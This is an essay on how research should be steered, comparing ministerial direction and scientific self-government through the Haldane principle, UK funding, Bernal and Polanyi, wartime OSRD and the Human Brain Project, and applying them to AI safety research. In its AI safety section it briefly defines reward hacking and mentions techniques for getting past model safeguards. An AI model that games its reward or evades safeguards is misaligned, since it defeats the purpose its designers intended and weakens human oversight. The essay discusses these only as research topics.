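# Central Direction or Scientific Self-Government: How Research Should Be Steered, and What It Means for AI Safety

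## What it means to steer research

The direction of research is the sum of the choices about what scientists study, how they study it and which findings they accept. Under *central direction*, an authority outside the working researchers, such as a ministry, a company's management or a charitable foundation, decides which aims, problems or methods they pursue. Under *self-coordination*, researchers choose their own problems and adjust to each other's published results, with no one in charge of the whole. The modern debate took shape in Britain around the Second World War, when the crystallographer J. D. Bernal called for the planning of science and the chemist Michael Polanyi defended its freedom. Almost every research system combines central direction with self-coordination, and people who argue about the mixture often have different choices in mind.

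### Who decides, and how many decide

People may dislike central direction because outsiders are deciding or because a single body is deciding. These complaints are separate, since one all-powerful committee can be made up of scientists, and ministries can compete with each other. There are therefore four possible arrangements, depending on whether scientists or outsiders decide and whether one body or several do.

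| | One body decides | Many decide |
|---|---|---|
| An outside authority | A weapons project under one minister | Several ministries and agencies with separate budgets |
| Practising researchers | A single council of eminent scientists | Thousands of scientists, each picking a problem |

Britain's wartime atomic bomb project answered to one outside authority. As the historian David Edgerton recounts in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, the government put it under a minister, Sir John Anderson, who appointed an executive from the chemical company ICI to run it. Both men were chemists by training, but their authority came from their positions, and the university scientists who did much of the work had not chosen them.

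British public research funding today is closer to a system of many outside authorities. The physicist Richard Jones describes these funders in Soft Machines' *UK science policy in transition*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for most research grants, spends about £9.6 billion a year. A newer agency, ARIA, has £1 billion over four years. The defence ministry's research budget is rising from £1.7 billion to £2.4 billion a year, and the health ministry spends around £2 billion. An applicant refused by one funder can sometimes try another, and no funder can shut down research that another wants to pay for.

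Central direction by a single scientific elite is harder to recognise, because it looks like self-government. For a long time, the minister appointed a board of about fifteen experts to govern each of Britain's research councils, which fund broad areas such as medicine or engineering. If the board thinks a chemist's whole approach is a dead end, the chemist is in much the same position as if a minister found it uninteresting. Jones, who sat on one of these boards, compares handing decisions to them with letting the Bank of England set interest rates. He distinguishes this from the more radical idea that the wider scientific community should decide, with no outside steering at all.

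Personal grants from the European Research Council come closer to that idea. They give individual scientists long-term money based on *peer review*, the judgement of proposals or papers by other researchers in the field, though a panel still picks the winners. The purest cases cost almost nothing. For example, a mathematician with a salary and a library can work on whatever seems promising.

### Levers and levels of choice

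Whoever decides needs a way to enforce the decision. A *lever* is a means of steering research, and there are five: money, permission, access, publication and careers.

Money is the most familiar means of steering research. In December 2025 UKRI divided its budget into "buckets", chiefly for curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and innovative companies. In *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, it called this the most significant change in how it allocates funds since it was founded. The size of the curiosity-driven bucket is a poor measure of how much scientists choose for themselves. Grove (2026), in *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?*, put that bucket at £3.7 billion for 2026-27, but researchers could bid for only about £815 million of it in grants for projects of their own devising. Roughly £2 billion more went to universities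 as block grants, which they spend on everything from doctoral studentships to new laboratories.

Permission is the power to decide whether work may go ahead. British researchers need a licence to experiment on animals, whoever funds the work. Access means control over something the work cannot do without, such as a telescope, a set of patient records or a powerful AI model. Control over publication is another lever, used by governments that classify findings, employers that vet their staff's papers and journals that reject submissions.

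Research is also steered through careers, which include hiring, promotion and standing, and this often happens by accident. Several research councils suspended grant applications during the 2026 reorganisation. Nobody had decided that people without permanent posts should leave British science, but one mid-career bioscientist, quoted by Grove, wrote that a delay that might irritate a senior professor could mean stalled contracts and a "destabilised career" for them.

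Each lever can affect any of four *levels of choice*. The aim is what the research is for, such as a cheaper battery. The problem is the question a group takes up, and the method is how the group tries to answer it. The verdict is the judgement on whether the answer is right.

A field can be directed at one level and free at another. Britain's quantum technology programme, which Jones describes in Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, is an example. The initiative came from outside the research councils. The government gave them extra money for it, then let experts and peer reviewers decide where the centres should be and which groups should join. Outsiders set the aim, but researchers had wide discretion over the problems they worked on. The arrangement did not affect how a group built its devices or whether other physicists believed its results.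 Ministers went further with graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and chose Manchester as the site of a new centre. Jones calls the quantum programme "steering" and the graphene centre "directing", though he concedes that any panel would probably have picked the university whose physicists had won a Nobel prize for the material.

Researchers can be free to decide details while the people above them keep very tight control. Edgerton remarks that a rule leaving researchers to settle "detailed priorities" would have been acceptable to Elena Ceaușescu, who presided over Romanian science during her husband's dictatorship. But researchers have no special claim to make every higher-level decision. Someone has to divide money between fields such as particle physics and mediaeval history, and Wakeham (2009), in *The Haldane Principle*, doubted that any researcher, however eminent, could directly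 compare a project in one with a project in the other.

Judging the results of research is different, because a minister's reasons for wanting a cheaper battery, however good, are not evidence that a given battery works.

### The Haldane principle

British politicians have tried for about sixty years to define which of these choices belong to ministers. Their usual answer is the *Haldane principle*, under which ministers set broad strategy and researchers decide which projects to fund. It is named after Richard Burdon Haldane, a lawyer and Liberal politician who chaired a committee on the machinery of government that reported in 1918.

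Haldane's committee did not propose the Haldane principle. As Wakeham points out, the committee wanted departments to commission research for their own policies and a separate ministerial department to look after "general research". It recommended no arm's-length bodies, and it was content to leave three politicians on the committee that ran medical research at the time. It came closest in a passage highlighted by Hennessy (2015) in *Debate on the Haldane Principle*, which said the state should pay for science "without close or habitual reference" to what any one department needed for its own administration. A minister would still answer to Parliament for the spending, and a small council of eminent scientists would vouch that the proposals were sound.

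Edgerton traced the principle to the Conservative politician Lord Hailsham, in 1963 or 1964. The head of the government's main civil research department had published a full account of the department in 1962 without mentioning any such principle. Edgerton also searched scientific journals and parliamentary debates and found no earlier use in this sense. Hailsham had overseen the research councils as a minister. In opposition, he used the principle against Labour's new Ministry of Technology and defended "an independent council of industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons". In the terms above, such a council is a single elite, and only partly a scientific one. By the report's centenary, UKRI's own Mark Walport acknowledged in *Delivering the lessons of Haldane* (Walport, 2018) that it was well known that the principle was not in the report.

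Hennessy thinks the rule has served the country well, even though its supposed history was invented. But for most of its existence it covered only a small part of government research. By Jones's figures, the research councils handled less than 15% of government research spending going into the 1980s, and departments directly controlled most of the rest. The councils' share had grown to about a third by 2015.

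In December 2010 the science minister, David Willetts, gave Parliament a detailed version of the principle, which appears in Hansard's *Written Ministerial Statements* (2010). Under it, ministers decide the total budget and how to divide it among the councils, the national academies and the universities. They may ask the councils to contribute to national priorities such as energy supply, and they approve large facilities. They have no say in which projects or people get money, or in how a council sets priorities within its allocation. The principle does not cover departments' own research budgets.

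Even a list this careful leaves a grey area, as Wakeham had warned the year before. If the government makes a council's funding conditional on joining a particular programme with other councils, it narrows the council's choices without choosing any project itself.

The Haldane principle became law through the bill that merged the councils into UKRI. At first the bill did not mention the principle, and it gave ministers power to direct UKRI's spending. Jones objected that this removed legal protections and relied on the goodwill of future governments. The government amended the bill in February 2017, and the British Academy (2017) welcomed the change as a safeguard for independence. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* is narrower than that welcome suggests. It defines the principle as the view that "decisions on individual research proposals are best taken following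 an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review.

Willetts's version said such decisions were "best taken by researchers themselves". The Act's definition omits those words, so it requires an evaluation without specifying who carries it out. It also omits his bar on ministers setting priorities within a council's allocation. Ministers need only "have regard to" the principle as defined, whereas UKRI must comply with any direction they give under section 102.

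On that definition, ministers can do a great deal without a breach. In November 2025 the science secretary, Liz Kendall, earmarked £8 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion for national priorities and denied that this offended against Haldane, according to Times Higher Education's *Kendall: Haldane not breached by research spending direction* (2025). As a reading of the Act that seems right, since she was choosing aims and not proposals. Ministers still treat some money as off limits by convention. When MPs asked in October 2026 where £1 billion for regional research clusters would come from, the science minister told them it would come from other UKRI activity and "clearly" not from discovery research, as reported by Salmon (2026), in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*

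The harder case is a government that wants to stop something. The Conservatives, now in opposition, have promised tighter rules on which projects UKRI may fund. They say the Haldane principle would not stop them, according to the headline of Times Higher Education's *Haldane won’t stop us defunding ‘bizarre’ research, Tories say* (2026). They may well be right, because a rule against funding a whole subject decides no individual proposal, so the statutory definition offers little protection against it. Jones had singled out a government instructing that whole areas should go unfunded as the thing "one should really worry about".

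### Open scientific practice

Researchers who are free from ministers' control still need to see each other's work to coordinate. *Open scientific practice* means publishing methods and results so that anyone competent can check, use and dispute them.

Suppose one laboratory finds that a promising treatment fails. If it publishes, other laboratories can try something else; otherwise, each may spend a year finding out the same thing. A central manager can prevent this duplication by reading everyone's confidential reports and reassigning people, which is roughly how a secret weapons project can function. Self-coordinating laboratories have no such manager and must rely on published results, so secrecy harms self-coordination more than it harms central direction. Secrecy also makes results harder to trust, since a result earns trust when people with no stake in it have tried to disprove it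 and failed.

Openness comes in degrees. If a paper describes an experiment on an AI model that outsiders cannot obtain, they can read and debate the result but cannot repeat the experiment.

### AI safety research

*AI safety research* is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend for it), evaluation (testing what a system can do and is inclined to do), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and resilience to misuse. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper listed five problems:

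- harmful side effects of pursuing a goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well by means its designers did not want;
- scalable oversight, or supervising systems on work that people cannot easily check;
- exploring safely while learning;
- coping with situations unlike those in training.

The field is small compared with the rest of AI. Of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 as purely about safety, just under 3%. They left out preprints, so the true volume is larger. They also found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure, because researchers can learn from each other's papers without writing together. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that two groups will coordinate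 just because both publish.

A few companies, one very large donor and several governments now set much of the AI safety agenda, so safety research is mostly steered by several outside authorities. Urgency is one of three features of the work that make the choice of arrangement pressing. Developers replace their models within months, so a finding that independent groups take five years to reach may come too late for the systems it concerns. This is a reason for someone to set priorities, but an authority that hurriedly backs the wrong approach loses just as much time.

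The second difficulty is access to models. The most capable ones belong to the companies that train them, called *frontier AI companies*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and evaluators may need a version without its safeguards. By granting or refusing this access, a company can decide which problems outsiders can study, even if it doesn't fund their research.

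Safety research can also be misused. A method for getting past a model's safeguards helps engineers repair them, but publishing it in full can also help attackers. Withholding it deprives other researchers of results they need to coordinate and to check each other's work. Someone has to decide which findings to withhold, and often that will be the company that would be embarrassed by their publication.

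## The argument for directing research from the centre

People who want an authority to steer research have to defend four claims:

1. Researchers left to themselves neglect some problems that society needs solved.
2. An authority can identify those problems.
3. The authority can move researchers onto them at an acceptable cost.
4. Society gains more from the move than it loses in discoveries that free choice would have produced.

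Neglect is the easiest of these claims to show. Advocates sometimes argue as if it were enough, but a critic can agree that researchers neglect malaria and still doubt that a ministry would choose better, or that good scientists would work on what it chose. The comparison with free choice is the hardest to make, because nobody can observe the discoveries scientists would have made if left alone.

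### What researchers neglect

Bernal (1938) made the boldest claim of neglect in *The Social Function of Science*, an essay that preceded his book of the same name. He wrote that starvation, disease, slavery and war now persisted only because people were tied to outdated political and economic systems. He was a Marxist and held that science could not develop fully in the service of humanity while capitalism lasted.

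Bernal believed that the world could already feed everyone. If so, the hungry lacked money or power, and moving chemists into food research would not have helped them much. His case for redirecting scientists therefore rests on problems with no known solution, such as diseases nobody could cure. He thought that a serious, well-funded drive could find their causes.

The essay is vague about how research would be redirected. Bernal wanted "conscious control of the whole of social life", yet he described science as a community in which "Not orders, but advice, determine action". It is unclear what would happen to a physicist who declined the advice. An admiring reviewer in The Spectator (*The Organisation of Man's Future*, 1939) thought four-fifths of the book's criticisms were just, but that Bernal had too much faith in organisation and was too charitable to Soviet science. Polanyi objected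 more fundamentally that no central body could know enough to direct research.

Twenty years later, economists also argued, without the Marxism, that research was being neglected. Richard Nelson, then at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 1959 that companies would do too little basic research because they could not foresee who would profit from it. One of his examples was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera and later found that they survived a dose that should have killed them. A company with a single product can rarely use such an unexpected discovery. One with products in many fields is more likely to find a use for it, but may wait years for a return, and its competitors can use published findings for free.

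*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) bases a general argument on the unusual properties of information as a product. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure it, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. The results are also hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they have no need to pay. Patents help, but any price above the cost of passing the information on will deter some people from using it. Companies therefore earn a return on their knowledge by restricting the use of something that could benefit everyone.

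Arrow also showed that the inventor's reward can fall short of an invention's benefit to society even when a patent works perfectly. Suppose a competitive industry makes a product at a cost of 60 and buyers take 100 minus the price, or 40 units. An invention lowers the cost to 50. The inventor can charge a royalty of at most 10 per unit, because firms would return to the old method if it were higher. The price stays at 60, and the inventor earns 400, which is the whole benefit. Now suppose the invention lowers the cost to 10 instead. The most profitable royalty is 45, so the price falls to 55 and the inventor earns 2,025. Buyers gain about 212, none of which goes to the inventor. If the product sold at its new cost, society would gain more, 450 from the small improvement and 3,250 from the large one. Arrow tentatively inferred a bias against major inventions.

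Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not depend on profit, should finance research. That is an argument for subsidy, which a government could provide while leaving scientists to choose what to study. Arrow came closer to central direction when he pointed out that each decision about what to study next should draw on everything learned so far, which is impossible when companies keep their results secret. But open publication can also spread that information, and he wanted a wide variety of studies at the start, when nobody knows which line of research is promising.

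The biochemist Terence Kealey rejects even the case for subsidy and argues that private funders would supply the research society needs. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that Kealey's own field refutes him, since companies develop almost all modern drugs with private money but rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research. Looking back at both papers in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still thought that business would underinvest, but he no longer accepted that academic scientists ignore practical needs. He wrote that by far the largest part of modern research is in fields that exist to solve practical problems, such as oncology and materials science. Scientists who choose freely within such fields are already working on many of the things Bernal wanted.

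Neglect is clearest where the people who need the research are poor. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, reported that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis made up 21% of the world's disease burden but received 0.31% of health research money. They argued that a company will ignore a disease when the number of people who have it, multiplied by what each can pay for a drug, is less than the cost of developing the drug, then about $800 million. A company would therefore ignore a disease that affects a million people unless each of them could pay $800. This is better evidence for Bernal's claim than most of his own, though it concerns companies more than scientists who choose their own research.

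### Identifying the problems

An authority also needs some way of telling which neglected problems deserve attention. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge, an American government nuclear laboratory, proposed five questions for this purpose in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). Two can be answered only by specialists, namely whether the field is ready for rapid progress and whether its scientists are any good. The other three are for outsiders, who ask whether the work serves a worthwhile technology, furthers human welfare and illuminates neighbouring sciences. Weinberg wanted outsiders involved because specialists share the same enthusiasms, and when oceanographers judge oceanography, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same".

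Weinberg then graded five fields, so his judgement can be checked against what happened. He gave molecular biology the highest marks and urged governments to put in as much money as it could absorb, which looks right. He marked down high-energy physics for its remoteness from other sciences and from human affairs. He gave nuclear energy strong marks, while admitting that he was not unbiased. He thought reactors that could tap the world's residual uranium and thorium were ten to fifteen years away and would take a tenth of the effort going into manned space flight. More than sixty years later, breeder reactors of the kind he had in mind generate very little of the world's electricity. His criteria may have been sound, but his enthusiasm for nuclear energy still made him too optimistic about it.

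Weinberg acknowledged that the criteria had limits. He noted that nobody who saw the first work on nuclear magnetic resonance could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. So he reserved the outsiders' questions for "Big Science" and was happy for society to support small, competent projects that failed all of them. He wanted outsiders to help set priorities, but he dismissed the idea of an all-knowing "supreme tribunal" as a myth and preferred many decision-makers who each kept the wider interest in view.

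His test of human welfare leaves open whose values should count. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's answer is *well-ordered science*, which pursues the goals well-informed citizens would endorse if they deliberated democratically and took each other's needs seriously. Dale Jamieson described the procedure in "Science's Social Responsibility", his 2002 review of Kitcher's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Citizens start with different preferences and revise them as they learn the facts and hear from each other. They list the problems they want addressed and give each a weight. Impartial experts estimate the chance of solving each one, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible research agendas, and the citizens vote. Science can be well-ordered without these meetings taking place, as long as its agenda matches the one they would have produced.

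Kitcher hoped the imaginary citizens would protect some research into the ultimate nature of things, but Jamieson saw no guarantee of this. Fair-minded deliberators might drop particle physics and spend everything on ageing. Larroulet Philippi objects in *Well-Ordered Science* that nobody can know what the citizens would decide, so their decision cannot serve as a benchmark. This objection is more damaging for anyone who wants to use the idea, and it seems right for close calls. But an authority can see that an agenda is badly wrong without knowing the perfect one. It is hard to imagine informed citizens giving 0.31% of the money to diseases that make up 21% of the disease burden, unless research on them were nearly hopeless. Imagining what citizens would decide can therefore expose gross neglect, but it helps much less in dividing the rest of a budget.

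### The American wartime research office

The largest test of whether an authority can redirect researchers, and whether doing so is worthwhile, took place in the United States. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, persuaded President Roosevelt to fund a weapons research committee. The next year Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also handled medicine and the development of working devices. It grew from eight people to about 1,500, according to NBER's *Crisis Innovation*, and closed in 1947.

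OSRD did most of its work through contracts. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) counts 2,254 of them, with 461 universities, companies and other contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 money. In the First World War the government had disrupted universities and firms by drawing scientists out of their laboratories. Bush instead paid the laboratories, with generous overheads of 50% for universities and 100% for companies, and often let companies keep the patents in return for a free licence for military use. When the parts of a problem were too closely connected to work on separately, OSRD brought people together in a new central laboratory at a university. The best known was the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar.

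Bush's office chose its projects with the military. The military described its needs, and the scientists judged what new technology might meet them. A project had to help win the war, so the office put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which it regarded as weapons for a later war. It also considered feasibility, mainly because good researchers were scarcer than money. The office still backed long shots, and some failed. Its chemists, for instance, never found a practical way to synthesise penicillin, but other groups learned to mass-produce it from mould.

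The redirection was large. Radar and related devices accounted for 0.2% of American patents between 1933 and 1940, but 6.6% of patents from OSRD contracts. For nuclear energy, the shares were 0.1% and 4%. The office also helped to produce new malaria treatments, the proximity fuze and major advances in electronics. Central direction is hard to fault as a way of getting particular things quickly. Physicists following their own interests seem very unlikely to have built working microwave radar by the middle of the war.

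Gross and Sampat asked what the effort did for American invention afterwards. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory. For each cluster they worked out the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, and compared it with patenting in every year from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, they estimated

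ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

with a separate β for each year. The cluster effect removes lasting differences between places and technologies, and the year effect removes national ups and downs. What remains in β is how much extra patenting went with a larger wartime share.

Before 1940, clusters that later received a lot of OSRD work were growing no faster than those that received little, but afterwards they grew faster. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and then rose to more than ten times that level by 1965. Neither the wartime inventors nor continued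 government money explains most of the growth. New firms and researchers gathered where the wartime work had been done.

Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose places and technologies for military need, not commercial promise, so it was not just picking those about to take off anyway. The parallel trends before the war support them. They concede that their main comparison cannot separate growth from movement between counties, so Middlesex may have gained engineers whom other counties lost. But American patenting in OSRD's technologies also pulled ahead of foreign patenting after the war, which suggests a national gain.

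The study compares places that received a great deal of directed research with places that received less. This leaves a larger gap in the argument for central direction, because the study does not show what would have happened if scientists had been given the same billions to spend as they liked. That funding might also have created lasting clusters, perhaps in other technologies.

### Bush against Kilgore

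Both sides in the debate over postwar research wanted the government to keep funding it, but they disagreed about who should control it. Senator Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat from West Virginia, had watched OSRD's money go to big companies and a handful of elite universities, which often kept the patents. In 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would fund basic and applied research on specific social and economic problems. It would spread the money across the country, own the resulting patents and answer to politicians.

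Bush replied in 1945 with the report *Science, The Endless Frontier*. He also wanted a single agency to support basic research at the best institutions, but he wanted scientists to run it with broad autonomy. The New York Times had called him "the czar of research", yet he recommended that peacetime science largely do without central direction. This was not necessarily inconsistent. In wartime, nearly everyone shared his goal and the military could say what it needed, and he may have doubted that either would be true in peacetime.

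Neither Bush nor Kilgore got what he wanted. President Truman insisted on appointing the new agency's director, and Congress took five years to create the agency, which became the National Science Foundation in 1950. By then, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over many of OSRD's remaining contracts. The foundation mostly reflected Bush's ideas, with scientists in charge and a focus on basic research, but its budget was small. The United States ended up with many outside authorities, each with its own mission, and research money remained as concentrated as Kilgore had feared.

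### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission backed Henry Markram's Human Brain Project, whose goal was to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*. Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, had argued that drugs for mental disorders came mostly from trial and error and that a better understanding of the brain would lead to better ones. The Commission hoped that the project and another long-term programme, on graphene, would boost European industry. The project's planned budget was €1 billion. It eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

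In July 2014, during the project's first year, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which several hundred others later signed. The project's leaders had planned to drop a group of laboratories working on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the next phase. The signatories thought this made an already narrow project narrower. They wanted an independent review of the project's science and management, and said that if the Commission would not fix the problems, it should give the money to individual investigators. They also threatened to boycott the project's calls for partners.

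The project brought in a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee largely sided with the critics in its March 2015 report. It blamed the project's leaders and the Commission for raising unrealistic expectations, and recommended that the project bring back cognitive neuroscience, concentrate on tools other scientists could use, and reform its governance. Around the same time, the project's board voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee, which included Markram.

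The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions, and Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* lists 3,137 publications. BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* also reports more than 160 digital tools and EBRAINS, an open research infrastructure. The European Commission credits the project with medical results, including better methods for treating unconscious patients, from Milan, and a device from Amsterdam that restores some sight to blind people. But €607 million in ordinary grants would also have produced thousands of papers and probably some useful devices, so the good work of the project's scientists doesn't by itself make it a success for central direction.

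In a 1962 comment printed with Arrow's paper, the RAND economist Charles Hitch warned about a change in how the American military bought aircraft. Before the war, companies built prototypes with their own money and the Air Corps flew them before choosing. By the 1950s the Air Force was choosing between drawings. Companies made optimistic promises at that stage, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and after the award there was no competitor left to turn to. The Commission likewise chose the Human Brain Project on the strength of a plan, which many neuroscientists thought impossible and which attracted money partly because it promised so much.

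### What separated the two

OSRD's problems had fairly clear tests of success, such as whether a radar set could detect aircraft at a useful range. Neuroscientists had no agreed test for a simulated brain, because a program could reproduce the firing of billions of cells without explaining how any of them contribute to memory or depression.

The Americans could also draw on existing science. British physicists had invented the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves, and a delegation brought one to the United States in 1940. The remaining work was very difficult engineering. Even the bomb started from the known fact of nuclear fission. Markram's team had to simulate an organ whose basic workings nobody understood, and a bigger computer could not make up for the missing knowledge.

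Soldiers and doctors were waiting for OSRD's results and would soon find out if those results didn't work. Nobody was waiting for a simulated brain in the same way, and the strongest demand was for tools. The brain simulation project became more useful as it turned towards them.

OSRD also gave researchers more freedom over method than the Human Brain Project did. It coordinated its contractors closely but did not commit them to a single way of making penicillin. The Human Brain Project began with one method, large-scale simulation, and its leaders pushed out people who studied the brain differently.

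Two cases cannot establish a rule, particularly when one was driven by the Second World War and had many times more money. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn of the limits to generalising from the war, and in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023), they recommend OSRD as an analogy for only some of today's problems. Still, the differences between the two cases make sense of both outcomes and suggest what to ask of any new proposal.

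### AI safety as a neglected problem

Arrow's reasoning applies quite directly to companies that compete to build more capable AI. Suppose that a month of extra safety testing would cost a company 10 in lost business and prevent expected harm of 50, of which only 5 would have fallen on the company itself. The testing is worth it for society, but it would leave the company 5 worse off. If the company publishes a better way of testing models, rivals can use it for free, and if it keeps the method secret, the rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. The pressure to skip testing is greater when even a short delay could lose a company its lead.

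Companies do have reasons to pay for some of this work, since a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell and a public disaster would be expensive. Neglect is therefore likely to be worst for work that benefits everyone or could produce unwelcome results, such as tests that work on any company's models, defences for the potential victims of misuse, and studies that might show a profitable product to be unsafe. Roytburg and Miller found that under 3% of AI conference papers were purely about safety. This is consistent with neglect but does not prove it, because nobody knows what the right share would be, and companies also do safety work that they never publish.

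Even if safety research is badly neglected, that alone does not mean an authority should choose the projects. Part of the problem is that companies lose ground to competitors when they spend longer on testing, and a rule that made every company test for the same extra month would greatly reduce this. Grants with few conditions could deal with another part. Central direction becomes attractive when specific work must be done by a certain date and nobody has a reason to do it.

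Some safety research seems similar to the problems OSRD worked on. Finding out whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen is a specific task with known methods from biology and software testing, and governments want the answer before the model is released. Securing a model's weights against theft is another such task, since computer security is an established discipline. A director could set goals like these and let several teams work out how to reach them.

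Alignment in general is closer to the Human Brain Project. Researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a system more capable than its testers has the goals they intended, and interpretability researchers are still working out what to look for inside a model. An authority that put most of the field's money behind one theory could repeat the project's mistake, with less time to correct it. Paying for shared tools, computing power and access to models would be safer, because researchers with rival theories could all use them.

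AI safety research may be as urgent as wartime research was, but its users have different incentives. The armed forces wanted the devices that OSRD was developing and had every reason to report failures. The most immediate users of safety research are the companies whose products it may delay. Anyone directing this research would need another user, such as a regulator or a government testing body, with the power to act on results that the companies do not want.

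## The argument that scientists coordinate themselves

Michael Polanyi's case against central direction starts from the premise that knowledge is spread across thousands of scientists. To choose the next problem well, a director would have to know what all of them know, and that changes whenever one of them publishes. Polanyi made the case most famously in *The Republic of Science* (1962), after more than twenty years of argument with Bernal and his allies.

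The historian Steven Shapin writes in the London Review of Books that Polanyi spent the 1920s at a research institute in Berlin. The state, industry and philanthropists funded it generously, and nobody demanded immediately useful results. Polanyi left for Manchester in 1933, after the Nazis took power. On a visit to Moscow in 1935 he met Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Communist theorist. Bukharin told him that Soviet scientists could study whatever they liked, and that genuine freedom would inevitably lead them to work that helped the current Five-Year Plan. Polanyi later said that this conversation first drove him to philosophy.

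### The jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi first argued that scientists who choose their own problems are already cooperating. Women shelling peas together would shell just as many if they moved to separate rooms. But scientists cut off from each other would soon use up the problems they could see, and progress would stop. Their work must therefore be coordinated in some way, although nobody gives orders.

He explained the coordination with a very large jigsaw puzzle that a group has to finish as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them would fail, because few of any one person's pieces would fit together. Giving everyone their own full set would do little better than leaving the job to the best solver. The fastest way is to have everyone work on one puzzle at the same table, so that when someone places a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible.

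Since nobody knows what the finished picture looks like, the group can only advance step by step. It does best when the person most competent to take each step decides on it. One helper might watch a stretch of the edge and a particular pile of pieces. Similarly, a scientist looks for a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for them, and other people are badly placed to judge how hard it would be for that scientist. Polanyi argued that if a single authority took over, the group could take only the steps that one person was able to notice, and science would come "virtually to a standstill".

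In *Science and Liberalism*, the philosopher Márta Fehér objects that the puzzle shows only that outside direction is unnecessary. She thinks Polanyi got the further claim that it is harmful from comparing science to a living organism. That is a little unfair to his 1962 essay, which attributes the harm to replacing many people's judgement with one person's. But the amount of harm depends on which decisions the authority takes over. A director who dictated every move would do as much damage as Polanyi feared, while one who only asked the group to start with the top left corner would lose much less of what its members know.

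### Who judges whether a piece fits

Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science, but Polanyi argued that scientists can still share standards because their areas of competence overlap. A chemist can judge some physics and some biology, and a biologist can judge some medicine. Chains of these overlaps connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine, and agreement spreads along them to form what he called scientific opinion.

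He thought scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, value and originality. Its value depends on how accurate it is, how much it matters to the rest of science and how interesting its subject is. Physics has a duller subject than biology but is more accurate and broader in scope, so both can be valuable. Judging work by its plausibility and value encourages conformity, but scientists give their highest honours to people who surprise them, which encourages dissent.

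Funders can also use common standards to decide where to put their money. If journals in one field accept much weaker papers than journals in another, too much effort is going into the first field. Polanyi did not mind whether the money came from the state or from private donors, as long as the funders followed scientific opinion and favoured the most promising people and subjects.

Polanyi acknowledged that this gives scientists great power over each other. Scientific opinion controls university appointments, journals, textbooks and even what schools teach. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing startling amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi believed they had missed nothing by ignoring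 it. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work, but accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks and frauds.

### The uses of relativity

In January 1945 Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on the BBC's *Brains Trust*, where they could not name a single technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, then forty years old. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy according to Einstein's equation E = mc². Polanyi concluded that Einstein could not have had such a use in mind when he started, especially since a dozen or more major discoveries had to come in between. In his view, the next step in science is unpredictable, and its practical benefits are "doubly unpredictable" because they are side effects of steps that nobody could foresee.

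The broadcast is weaker evidence than Polanyi thought. He and Russell could not answer the question that January because the bomb project was secret, but the scientists working on it could have. The point about Einstein is a sound objection to choosing basic research by its eventual uses. A director can still take up a use once the discoveries have been made, as the American wartime research office did with fission.

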